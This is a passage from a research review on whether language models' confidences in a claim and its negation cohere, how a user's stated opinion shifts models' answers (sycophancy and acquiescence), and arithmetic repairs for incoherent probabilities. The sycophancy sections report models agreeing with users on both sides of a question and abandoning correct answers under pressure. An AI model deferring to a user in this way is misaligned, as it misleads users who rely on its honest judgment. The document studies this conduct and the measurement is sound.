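Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models on 100 combinations of a share and a date. Each model saw the share's previous 60 daily returns and forecast the next one. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the certain and the impossible event. These 14 events form seven pairs of an event and its complement. The researchers asked each question in a separate session.

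The score is L, the guaranteed profit from bets on all 14 events, so it measures more than whether confidence in a claim and in its negation add up. Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

L still limits how far a pair can violate the complement rule. A pair with deviation d guarantees a profit of |d| / 2, so no pair can deviate by more than 2L. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit therefore implies that its pairs' sums differed from 1 by at most about 0.004 on average. For Mistral Small 3.2, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.4, which is too loose to show how much of its incoherence involved negation.

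The models ranked similarly on coherence and Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is partly because incoherence itself worsens the Brier score, as the arithmetic in the previous section shows. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Profits varied by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores stayed between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score.

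Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about an event and its complement in the same query lowered the profit, but asking about two events that weren't complements raised it. So the reduction came from seeing the complement, not just from answering two questions at once. Asking about all 14 events together brought the profit close to zero.

Even the most coherent of the fifteen models was sensitive to details that don't affect the logic of the question. Its forecasts became more coherent when it was given a table showing how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when it was told to count those returns. Naming the company or adding a news headline about it also made the forecasts less coherent.

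Irrelevant notes from the user had a larger effect and in some cases increased the profit about tenfold. The profit rose most when the user said they felt optimistic, or that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. If the 70% note moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, coherent answers of 0.4 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation become 0.43 and 0.61, which sum to 1.04. Even a mention of the user's morning coffee significantly raised the profit.

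The profit also rose when the events spanned several days or two shares, and not only because there were more questions. With the number of events held fixed, sets with an extra logical link between events gave higher profits, by 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days.

### Why the results differ

Of the possible explanations, the readout has the cleanest evidence. When Li and colleagues switched Qwen from first-token probabilities to written numbers on the same 480 pairs, its average deviation fell by more than half and the direction of the error changed. However, this comparison covers only one model, and asking for a number also changes the end of the prompt.

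Smaller differences in how confidence is measured may matter less. Freedman and Toni tested GPT-4o mini both by averaging five written answers and by taking a weighted average of the numbers it was most likely to write next. The share of pairs off by more than ten points was 52.9% with the first method and 54.9% with the second.

Tests have also isolated the effect of whether the model can see the complement, but only in GPT-OSS-120B and with a measure that covers more than negation. Seeing the complement may have contributed to GPT-5's nearly perfect result on the election test. No version of that test put each question in a separate session, so the size of any contribution is unknown.

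The evidence on reasoning is weaker. In Freedman and Toni's tests, asking older models to think step by step made no difference on average, but those models weren't trained to reason at length as newer ones are. *Latent Coherence* compared different wordings of the same question and found that a model was no more coherent when it reasoned for longer, but this was the harder test, and all seven models reasoned at least a little. None of these studies tested a recent model on the same claims and negations with reasoning on and off, so they can't show whether Qwen did poorly because it wasn't reasoning.

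Stronger models usually do better, but nobody has separated the effect of strength from the effects of other differences between models. Zhu and Griffiths came about as close as any of these studies by comparing two LLaMA-2 models. The larger one was more coherent, but they weren't testing the complement rule. Some results also count against a simple effect of strength. Gemma 2 did worse than Gemma, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was more coherent on share returns than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

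Jev's average deviation varied with the type of claim. With the same readout, it was 0.080 on ChaosNLI and 0.036 on the medical questions. In the audit mentioned earlier, it was 0.016 when Jev sorted texts by topic. But the datasets also differ in other ways, including how certain Jev was of its answers. Jev deviates most when it is uncertain, so a dataset of easy questions will make it look more coherent.

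Models may also be more coherent when the prompt contains enough information to calculate the answer. They can then work out the probabilities of a claim and its negation from the same numbers, even in separate sessions. The harder test in *Latent Coherence* supports this. All seven models were nearly coherent on the simpler made-up cases that stated every probability, and most did worse when words such as "usually" replaced the numbers. The claims Freedman and Toni used, such as one about left-handed people's IQ, came with no numbers. But their models were also about two years older, so the type of claim and the age of the model could each account for much of the difference between the two papers' results.

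Li and colleagues have published their questions and code, so a tester could separate some of these causes without a new dataset. The tester could run one recent model on the 480 pairs in separate sessions, with reasoning on and off, and have it write its confidence as a number both times. Any difference beyond random variation would then come from the reasoning.

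## How question wording and the user's opinion shift the answers

In most of the tests described so far, the person asking expressed no view, but real users often say what they believe. When they do, a "yes" to a false claim may come from sycophancy towards the user or from acquiescence (a general tendency to say "yes"), and one question isn't enough to tell which.

### Crossing the claim with the user's opinion

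A tester can separate the two with six questions, asking about a claim A and about its negation, in separate sessions, for each of three users: one who expresses no view, one who asserts A and one who denies it. Suppose the encyclopedia's checker answers as follows when the editor asks whether a newspaper cutting supports a sentence.

| The editor's stated view | Confidence in A | Confidence in not A | Sum |
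|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The source supports the sentence (A) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| The source does not support it (not A) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Each row satisfies the complement rule, so the shift appears only when the rows are compared. The checker gives A 0.80 when the editor asserts A, and gives not A 0.60 when the editor asserts not A. Across the two rows, its confidences in the statement the editor asserted therefore sum to 1.40, and its confidences in the statement the editor rejected sum to 0.60. A tester who compares a claim with its negation under only one of these framings will miss the sycophancy.

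Now suppose another checker answers 0.70 to A and 0.50 to not A whatever the editor says. Its answers sum to 1.20 in every row, which is acquiescence, and a negation check with a neutral editor is enough to find it. But its confidence in the asserted statement also sums to 1.20, so a sum above 1 there doesn't prove sycophancy. The tester needs a second sum. Let U be the sum for the statements the user asserts and R the sum for the statements the user rejects. If acquiescence adds a to every confidence, and the user's opinion moves every confidence by s towards the user's side, then

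U = 1 + 2a + 2s and R = 1 + 2a − 2s,

which gives

a = (U + R − 2) / 4 and s = (U − R) / 4.

The first checker has a = 0 and s = 0.20, and the second has a = 0.10 and s = 0. A checker with both faults would give 0.90 and 0.70 to the statements the editor asserts and 0.30 and 0.50 to those the editor rejects. U is then 1.60 and R is 0.80, and the formulas give a = 0.10 and s = 0.20. A confidence near 0 or 1 has little room to move, so a and s can't stay constant. In that range, the calculation works better with logits, which sum to 0 for a claim and its negation when the confidences are coherent.

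A sum of 1.40 can be coherent, because the editor's opinion may be evidence. If the editor is equally likely to assert either statement, a coherent checker's average confidence in the asserted statement equals the accuracy it expects of the editor, here 1.40 / 2, or 70%. The neutral answer of 0.60 fits this, since it is the average of 0.80 and 0.40. The checker's answers are reasonable if editors are right about such sentences 70% of the time, but if editors are guessing, the sum should be 1.

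In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad similarly conclude that sycophancy mostly comes from giving an unsupported opinion too much weight as evidence, and that seeking the user's approval explains less of it than researchers often assume. They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer, and added a sentence favoring a wrong option. The models followed the sentence most often when it was attributed to an expert or a reference work, less often when it was attributed to the user, and least often when it was attributed to an unspecified third party. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference.

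*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) gives a real example of a large U. Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that the user held one side of a topic in some sessions and the opposite side in others. On seven of 25 topics, mostly matters of taste such as cats versus dogs, the model usually agreed with both sides. Its average agreement was 93.2%, so U was about 1.86. "Cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats" can both be false but can't both be true, so a sum that high is hard to justify.

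Testing both sides also showed that the model wasn't being sycophantic when it agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, because it mostly rejected the claim that movies are better. It agreed with false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time, so it wasn't saying "yes" to everything. However, Buchan's main test didn't include users without an opinion, so some of the agreement on matters of taste could be acquiescence.

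### A lean towards "no"?

Braun tested for acquiescence by asking five models to classify legal texts with one of two labels, such as "valid" or "void". He then turned the choice into yes/no questions. In English, the models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second label. When Braun asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means the clause is valid, four of the five models again seemed to say "no" too often. Braun concluded that the models lean towards "no" whatever it means. The models showed no clear pattern in German or Polish.

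The result for "disagree" depends on a questionable comparison. In that question, "no" corresponds to the first label, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the models had chosen the second. All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first label. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose the first label for 2,915 of 3,394 English texts but answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" for only 1,390. Both kinds of question moved answers away from the first label. The original prompt always listed that label first, so a preference for the first option could explain both shifts without any lean towards "no".

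Braun's counts also allow a direct check of the complement rule. If a model must take a side, the percentage of texts for which it answers "yes" to "Do you agree?" and the percentage for which it answers "yes" to "Do you disagree?" should add up to 100%.

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 59.0% | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41.7% | 78.4% | 1.20 |
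| Gemma 2 27B | 75.3% | 52.7% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 92.1% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 56.5% | 0.98 |

By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes". A model that misreads "disagree" could produce the same numbers, and because they are shares of answers across many texts, they are weak evidence of confidence in any one text. Even so, the lean towards "no" that Braun reported may not hold for language models in general. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen's first-token answers and Jev's also leaned in opposite directions.

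### Stronger and weaker nudges

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures how a user's opinion, expressed with more or less certainty, affects a model's answers. It adds a short remark to a question, such as "It is probably the case", and compares the answers with those given when the remark is "It is probably not the case". The remarks have three levels of certainty and four grammatical forms: a plain statement, a statement with a tag such as "isn't it?", an imperative such as "Consider that it is certainly the case", and a negative question such as "Isn't it certainly the case?"

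Their score is

S = log₁₀ [(P(yes after a nudge for) + τ) / (P(yes after a nudge against) + τ)],

where P is the share of questions with that answer and τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. If a model says "yes" to 60% of questions after a nudge towards "yes" and to 30% after a nudge away from it, S is 0.30. A score of 1 means a tenfold difference, and a negative score means that the model tends to go against the user. The question never changes, so the test covers two of the six cells in the crossed design, the claim with a user for it and the claim with a user against it. A constant lean towards "yes" can't create a positive score, though it can shrink one by raising both shares.

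Bhalla and Gligorić tested three Claude models, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 4B. Each model gave one-word answers to 500 questions from each of three datasets. In the first, the question is whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly, and in the second, which of two responses is better. The third contains contested yes/no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. On the Reddit posts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral, equivalent to factors of about 1.3 and 3.3. The only negative average was Claude Haiku 4.5's on the contested questions.

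More certain remarks usually had larger effects. When Claude Sonnet chose between two responses, its score was 0.05 after "Maybe it's A", 0.76 after "It's probably A" and 1.50 after "It's certainly A". Imperatives were the only form with a positive score in every test. In the full results, their effect grew with each level of certainty in only 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, although Bhalla and Gligorić write that it did so in all the models.

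The size of a score depends on which answer one counts. If nudges move "yes" from 60% to 90%, S is 0.18, but counting "no", which moves from 40% to 10%, gives 0.60 for the same behavior. Very high scores also depend on τ. Mistral's highest score was 5.97, for "Consider that it's certainly A". With 500 questions, a score above about 2.7 is possible only if the model never chose A after the opposite nudge, so Mistral chose A about 93% of the time after one nudge and never after the other. That is extreme sycophancy, but with a τ of 0.001 the same answers would have scored about 3.

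#### Models that went against the user

Some scores on the contested questions were clearly negative. Claude Haiku said "yes" about a ninth as often after "Isn't it certainly the case?" as after "Isn't it certainly not the case?" Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus also had negative scores for this pair of remarks. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest that a leading question about a contested topic may push Haiku toward the opposite answer.

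Ambiguity is another possible cause. A model that answers "yes" after "Isn't it certainly not the case?" may be agreeing with the remark, as with the negated questions discussed earlier, but the scoring counts this as "yes" to the original question. The other two datasets support this explanation, since their answers were unambiguous labels such as "A" and "B" and no score on them fell below −0.02.

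#### A prompt that imagines the opposite opinion

One of the two remedies Bhalla and Gligorić compared on the contested questions was a plain instruction that included the words "Do not be sycophantic". It helped some models but made Llama more sycophantic and Haiku more inclined to contradict the user.

The other remedy had the model work through five steps before its final word:

1. Note which way the user's remark points and give a first answer.
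2. Give the answer it would have given after the opposite remark.
3. Judge the question from general knowledge.
4. Say what it would answer if it ignored the user.
5. Weigh these and give a final answer.

The prompt began with ten worked examples, five ending in agreement with the user and five in disagreement. Llama's score for remarks of medium certainty fell from 0.97 to 0.07. Most other scores also came close to zero, but for the most certain remarks Gemma's was still 0.37 and Haiku overcorrected to −0.37. The same examples mostly helped on the other two datasets too. When Bhalla and Gligorić added real evidence, Claude Sonnet still responded to it, so the prompt hadn't simply made it ignore the user.

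Imagining the opposite remark may not be what makes the five-step prompt help. That prompt also contains the plain instruction, the examples and room to reason, whereas the plain instruction on its own allowed only a one-word answer.

Plain instructions were also unreliable in other tests. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged between the user and another party. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic biased it against the user, and Qwen2.5-7B remained strongly biased in the user's favor under every instruction. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against deferring to the user did reduce that deference, but also made models less willing to accept a correction from a reliable source. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across their frontier models. Claude Opus 5 showed the same trade-off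 without any instruction. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Who holds the opinion

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of presenting a user's opinion on questions with a known answer. It tested 14 open-weight models on 42,608 short factual questions, each asked once with no opinion, once with a correct opinion and once with an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate after a correct opinion and least accurate after an incorrect one. Larger models abandoned correct answers less often, but were no better at correcting their wrong answers when the user's opinion was also wrong.

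The framing with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was incorrect, accuracy fell by 0.29, to 0.28. The next largest drop, 0.16, came from attributing X to an expert whom the user did not claim to know. But in the first framing the user has said what "we" think, so X is a correct reply to the question as worded, whatever the facts are. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this framing may have changed the task. The drop to 0.28 is therefore weak evidence that presenting an opinion as shared makes models less accurate about the facts.

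Claims about the user's expertise had almost no effect. Accuracy changed by at most 0.02 depending on whether the user claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in another area or not an expert. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports a similar result. The models it tested agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and presenting the user as a beginner or as advanced changed each model's rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points.

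This seems to conflict with the large effect of experts in Shapira and colleagues' tests, but the difference may depend on who the expert is. Seo and colleagues also found that an outside expert had more influence than most other sources, while "I am an expert" added little to "I think". Models may learn to discount what users claim about themselves but treat a quoted expert as a source, though neither study tested this.

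### Asking, asserting and fishing for agreement

A model may respond differently to a user who types "Al dente pasta is better than soft pasta" than to one who asks whether it is. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions and turned each into statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."). They included negated versions but averaged over them when comparing the forms. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote replies of 150 to 200 words, and two models rated each reply for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

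Replies to questions scored close to zero on the sycophancy scale, and replies to the other forms scored 24 percentage points higher. Convictions produced more sycophancy than beliefs, and beliefs more than plain statements. The gap between questions and assertions may partly come from the scale itself, which covers excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences. A neutral question states no view to agree with, so a reply to it is unlikely to score high on those items. The comparison among statements, beliefs and convictions doesn't have this problem, because all three state a view.

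Dubois and colleagues also had models rewrite an assertion as a question before replying. This reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic, especially when one model rewrote the assertion and another answered without seeing the original. The instruction also helped, though it didn't in some of Bhalla and Gligorić's tests. A model writing free prose can sound less flattering in many ways that a one-word answer doesn't allow, such as dropping a compliment.

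If models agree more when the user sounds certain, they should say "yes" more often to "Luna is the better choice, right?" than to "Is Luna the better choice?" Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested this with 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. The first version of the paper, from July 2026, covered 45 models, and the October version covers 106. Parikh asked about both options for each decision, in separate sessions, so that a preference for one of them would cancel out. The models answered "yes" or "no", and the table shows the average share of "yes" answers.

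| Form of the neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

The confident tag, "right?", lowered agreement, and the tentative one raised it. The drop with "right?" appears mostly in newer models. For the first form of the question, "right?" raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by 4 points and lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's by 28. In the Claude family, it raised Claude 3 Haiku's agreement by 7 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 39. Training against sycophancy is one possible cause, but Parikh's data can't separate it from other differences between old and new models.

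The neutral question used as a baseline matters as much as the tag, and the same models can look resistant or balanced depending on its wording. "Should I go with Luna?" gets a "yes" 71% of the time because either name would do, which leaves more room for agreement to fall. Compared with that baseline, adding "right?" lowered agreement significantly in 81 models and raised it significantly in none. When the baseline listed both names, "right?" lowered agreement in 14 models and raised it in 12.

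Parikh also had the user announce a decision by saying, "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" This raised agreement by 24 points on average and had the same effect in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most. Average agreement across the two options was then about 72%, which corresponds to a U of about 1.44 in the crossed design, compared with a neutral sum of 0.96. These values are close to the invented checker's 1.40 and 1.00. The comparison is loose because the figures are shares of "yes" answers and the prompt didn't name the other option, so the two statements aren't true negations of each other.

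#### Does certainty raise or lower agreement?

Expressing certainty raised agreement in the tests by Dubois and colleagues and mostly raised it in those by Bhalla and Gligorić, but Parikh's confident tag lowered it. These results are consistent if newer models react to the tag itself. Announcing a decision signals the user's preference at least as strongly as "right?" does, yet it had the opposite effect. In the full results of Bhalla and Gligorić, adding a tag to a plain statement with "certainly" also lowered the sycophancy score, in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. Claude Sonnet's score on the contested questions fell from 1.18 to −0.53. Some of that drop may come from the ambiguity of "yes", but the scores also fell where the answers were labels.

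Findings on hesitation also conflict. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive framing, but in Parikh's, "maybe?" produced more agreement than the neutral question. Adding "maybe?" changes what the model has to judge, because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might Luna be better?", and a model can truthfully say "yes" to that for both names. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" doesn't change the factual question. Parikh accepts that this explains part of the effect. The gap between "maybe?" and "right?" was smaller for "Should I go with Luna?", where the two readings differ less, but it was still 21 points.

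Parikh checked for a habit of saying "yes" by replacing "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and varying which letter meant which. Much of the older models' extra agreement after "right?" then disappeared, falling from 16 points to 0 for Qwen2.5-72B. The newer models' resistance remained. So the apparent deference of some older models was partly a habit of saying the word "yes", which a tester can detect only by changing the answer labels or asking about the negation.

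### How far an opinion pushes, and how firmly the answer was held

Most of these studies count how often an answer changes, so their results depend on both the strength of the user's influence and the model's initial confidence in its answer. Suppose one model gives the right option a probability of 0.60 and the wrong one 0.40, while another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. A user backs the wrong option, which influences both models equally, lowering the log-odds of the right option by 1. The first model's probability for the right option falls to 0.36, so its answer changes, while the second model's falls only to 0.87, so its answer stays the same.

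Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, therefore measure the two separately. The *gap* is the lead of the model's own answer over the option the user names:

gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(named option).

The *push* is how much the user's remark reduces the gap. An answer can switch to the named option only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. In the example, the push is 1 in both cases, so the answer can switch when the original gap is 0.41 but not when it is 2.94.

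Some of the effect of adding an opinion comes from mentioning the claim, not from deference to the person who holds the opinion. Yao and colleagues tested a control sentence that only mentions an option, "One of the listed options is X", and found that it had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing X. A test that adds an opinion should therefore compare it with a neutral mention of the same claim.

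*BASIL* (2025) measures confidence as a written number. It asks for the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's prediction and with the user's prediction. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, instead infer confidence from ordinary prose. They have two models estimate the probability that a user's message implies for a claim, c_user, and the probability that the reply implies, c_model, and then fit

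logit(c_model) = α + β · logit(c_user)

for each of 349 claims. The score is 100 times the average β. In conversation, the current flagship models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. With a score of 28, a user who goes from sounding undecided to sounding 90% sure would move a model from 0.60 to about 0.74. The checker in the opening example would score about 41 if the editor sounded 90% sure each way. When users set a task that took the claim for granted, the flagship scores rose to between 17 and 70.

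Each of the 18 models in the study scored 8 to 22 points higher on conversational messages written by one model than on those written by another, though the ranking hardly changed. To check the estimates for coherence, Botas and colleagues had the judging model rate the same reply for a claim and for its negation. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by only 0.029 on average. This shows that the judge reads a single reply consistently, but the check doesn't test whether a model's separate replies about a claim and its negation agree.

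| Study | What it records | Does it measure confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Braun | Labels and yes/no answers across many texts | No |
| Bhalla and Gligorić | One-word answers, one per question | No |
| Dubois and colleagues | A rating of how sycophantic a reply is | No |
| Parikh | Yes/no answers, four per question | Too few samples for a single question |
| Seo and colleagues | Short answers and their average log-probability | Only in the answer given, which may change |
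| Buchan | Twenty sampled answers per statement | Roughly, as a share of samples |
| Yao and colleagues | Next-token log-odds | Yes |
| *BASIL* | Written probabilities | Yes |
| Botas and colleagues | The probability that a reply implies | Yes, as expressed in prose |

A share of "yes" answers measures a model's confidence only if the answers come from repeated samples of one question. A model that says "yes" to 60% of 500 different questions could be certain of every answer. The three studies that clearly measure confidence vary the user's opinion but don't ask about the negation in a separate question, so they can measure how far an opinion moves a model's confidence, but not whether the model also leans towards "yes".

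### Where in training the deference comes from

Researchers often blame sycophancy on *preference training*, the stage of post-training based on human preferences, because people tend to prefer agreement. Two studies from late 2026 tested this on open models with released checkpoints (saved versions) from each stage of training. Both found that much of the sycophancy appears before preference training.

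Yao and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints from five model families and found two kinds of deference with different origins. One is following a claim that appears in the prompt next to the question. The base models already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. Post-training mostly changed the size of these effects, not their order. It also made the margin by which models preferred their own answers two to twenty times as large, so tuned models often changed their answers less even when the claim shifted their preferences just as much. Counting changed answers would therefore make post-training seem to have reduced this kind of sycophancy.

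The other kind is giving up an answer after the user objects, for example with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave in more often than its base. This tendency had already appeared after *supervised fine-tuning*, the training on example responses that precedes preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, preference training then reduced it. When the objection named another answer, the tuned OLMo 2 models switched on all the questions where they had been most sure. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model responding to evidence should yield less when it has more reason to be confident.

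*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with three model families and three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of their score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But the benchmarks count answers and rated replies, so a small change in score could hide a larger increase in the influence of the user's opinion, offset by the model's greater confidence in its own answer.

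The two studies disagree about base models. Yang and colleagues found that base models switched to a wrong answer in 59% to 78% of cases on the benchmark in which a user argues against a correct answer, more often than after fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues used a bare expression of doubt, while the benchmark adds justifications and citations, which might sway even a model that weighs evidence sensibly. Base models also held their answers less firmly, so the same argument would change more of them.

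Parikh's results are a reason not to dismiss preference training as a cause. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of "I've settled on Luna" rose from 19 points before preference training to 42 points after it. That test concerns matters of taste, where agreeing with the user doesn't make an answer less accurate, so training on people's preferences may have more influence there than on questions with a right answer. None of the open models that Parikh followed through training came to resist "right?", so the published recipes seem to lack whatever causes that resistance in recent commercial models.

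## Repairing the answers without training

A user who can't retrain a model can still correct its answers. If the encyclopedia's checker gives a claim 0.10 and its negation 0.40, the user can adjust the two numbers with simple arithmetic to make them sum to 1. Several formulas do this, and each is based on a different assumption about how the answers went wrong.

### Dividing and averaging

One repair divides the confidence in the claim by the sum of the two confidences:

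P(A) / (P(A) + P(not A)).

Another uses the fact that 1 − P(not A) is a second estimate of the confidence in A, and averages the two estimates:

(P(A) + 1 − P(not A)) / 2.

If a model's confidence is 0.10 in a claim and 0.40 in its negation, dividing the claim's confidence by the sum of the two gives 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. Averaging the claim's confidence with one minus the negation's gives (0.10 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.35. For confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, the two methods give 0.90 / 1.70 = 0.53 and (0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.55.

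Division is correct if the error multiplied both confidences by the same factor, as when halving turns 0.20 and 0.80 into 0.10 and 0.40. Averaging is correct if the error raised or lowered both by the same amount, as when a bias towards "no" lowers 0.35 and 0.65 by 0.25 each, which also gives 0.10 and 0.40. Averaging also makes sense if the two errors are random and similar in size, because they partly cancel.

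A constant lean can't add 0.25 to a confidence of 0.90, so near 0 and 1 it is more realistic to assume that the lean shifts the log-odds. The matching repair averages the two estimates as logits:

logit r = (logit P(A) − logit P(not A)) / 2,

where r is the repaired confidence in A.

| Answers for A and not A | Divided by the sum | Averaged | Averaged as logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
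| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

In the last row, the model gives both statements a very low probability, and the repaired number depends mostly on which formula is used. Qwen's first-token readout also often gave both statements a low probability, though usually not as low. Sending such a sentence to the editor is safer than trusting any of the three numbers.

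The result of division also depends on whether one rescales the "yes" or the "no" answers. If the probability of "yes" is 0.10 for the claim and 0.40 for its negation, the probabilities of "no" are 0.90 and 0.60. A "no" to the negation supports the claim, so dividing the "no" answers by their sum gives the claim 0.60 / 1.50 = 0.40 instead of 0.20. Both kinds of averaging give the same result with either answer. Dividing the "yes" answers is therefore justified only if there is reason to think that the error has inflated or deflated "yes" rather than "no".

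Averaging a label with its negation doesn't always help when their errors are unequal, as the results for Jev and Qwen show. The coherent average for a single label was 0.333. Averaging each label with its negation would move Jev's average from 0.380 to 0.353 and that of Qwen's first-token readout from 0.238 to 0.370, both closer to 0.333. But it would move the average of Qwen's written numbers from 0.342 to 0.315, which is further away. Most of the error in the written numbers was in the negations, so it would be better to ignore the negations in that case.

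It is hard to know in advance which question form to trust. Li and colleagues found that Jev's confidence in negated statements was, on average, 0.029 too high for the sentence pairs and 0.029 too low for the medical questions. A correction fitted to one dataset would have increased the error on the other.

None of these formulas changes a pair that already sums to 1. If a model's confidence in a claim and its negation shifts towards the user's opinion, from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.75 and 0.25, the formulas can't undo the shift. That takes a different kind of repair, such as the earlier prompt that has the model imagine the opposite opinion.

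### Several related claims

Repairing pairs one at a time may leave other rules broken. After averaging, Jev's confidences in each label and its negation would sum to exactly 1, but the confidences in the three labels would still sum to 1.06 on average. The alternative is to adjust all the answers together.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, treat a list of confidences as a point in space. The coherent lists form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The repair moves the model's point to the nearest point of that shape. If q_i is the model's confidence in claim i and r_i is the repaired one, it minimizes

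Σ_i (r_i − q_i)²

over all coherent lists r. Because the shape has no dents, there is only one nearest point. For a claim and its negation, that point is the result of averaging.

In the forecasts of share returns described earlier, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined, which is 0.0334 more than the separate answers add up to. In the nearest coherent set, this gap is split equally among the three answers, raising the first two to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowering the third to 0.8056. A tester who has reason to trust one answer more can give it a larger weight in the sum so that it moves less.

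The choice of distance matters here too. Suppose the checker gives 0.90, 0.50 and 0.05 to three possible opening years for a bridge, one of which must be right. The nearest coherent set is 0.70, 0.30 and 0, which rules out the third year. Dividing each number by their total instead gives 0.62, 0.34 and 0.03. Turning a small probability into zero is risky if anyone later multiplies that probability by a large loss.

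*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much models' probabilities must change to become coherent, for statements that may be true, false or neither. The probabilities were almost never exactly coherent, but usually needed only modest changes.

Another repair imposes the rules of probability before the model writes a number. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) does this with a model's internal representations, and reports that the recovered probabilities are coherent and more accurate than the written ones. Models whose written answers were more coherent also yielded better recovered probabilities. Unlike the other repairs, this one needs access to the model's internals.

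### DINCO: discounting an answer by its rivals

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) repair a model's confidence in its own answer by asking it about rival answers instead of the negation. They call the method DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence).

One method corrects for *suggestibility*, a model's tendency to become more confident in a claim because it appears in the prompt. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. The method is based on the assumption that suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence by a factor β that is about the same for all rival answers to one question. If the underlying confidences sum to 1, the stated ones sum to β, so dividing by their total removes the bias.

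The full method has five steps:

1. The model answers the question and generates rival answers, called distractors. Where possible, this uses beam search, which keeps track of several likely answers at once.
2. In separate prompts, the model gives its confidence that each answer is correct, either through the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" or as a written percentage.
3. A small second model estimates how far the answers overlap. A distractor counts for less if it repeats another one or doesn't contradict the first answer.
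4. The confidence in the first answer is divided by the weighted total, unless the total is below 1.
5. The result is averaged with the share of sampled answers that agree with the first one, a measure known as self-consistency.

The exception in step 4 covers cases where the list of rivals may have missed the right answer. Because of it, the step can lower a confidence but never raise it. If a model gave a claim 0.90 and its negation 0.80, the step would lower the claim's confidence to 0.53. If the model gave them 0.10 and 0.40, the claim's confidence would stay at 0.10.

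The discount can be large. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, it answered two with 100% confidence. Asked separately about the other numbers from one to ten, it gave 80% to five and ten and 100% to the rest, including the correct answer, three. The weighted total was 9.56, which cut its confidence in "two" to 10%.

#### Are models more suggestible when they know less?

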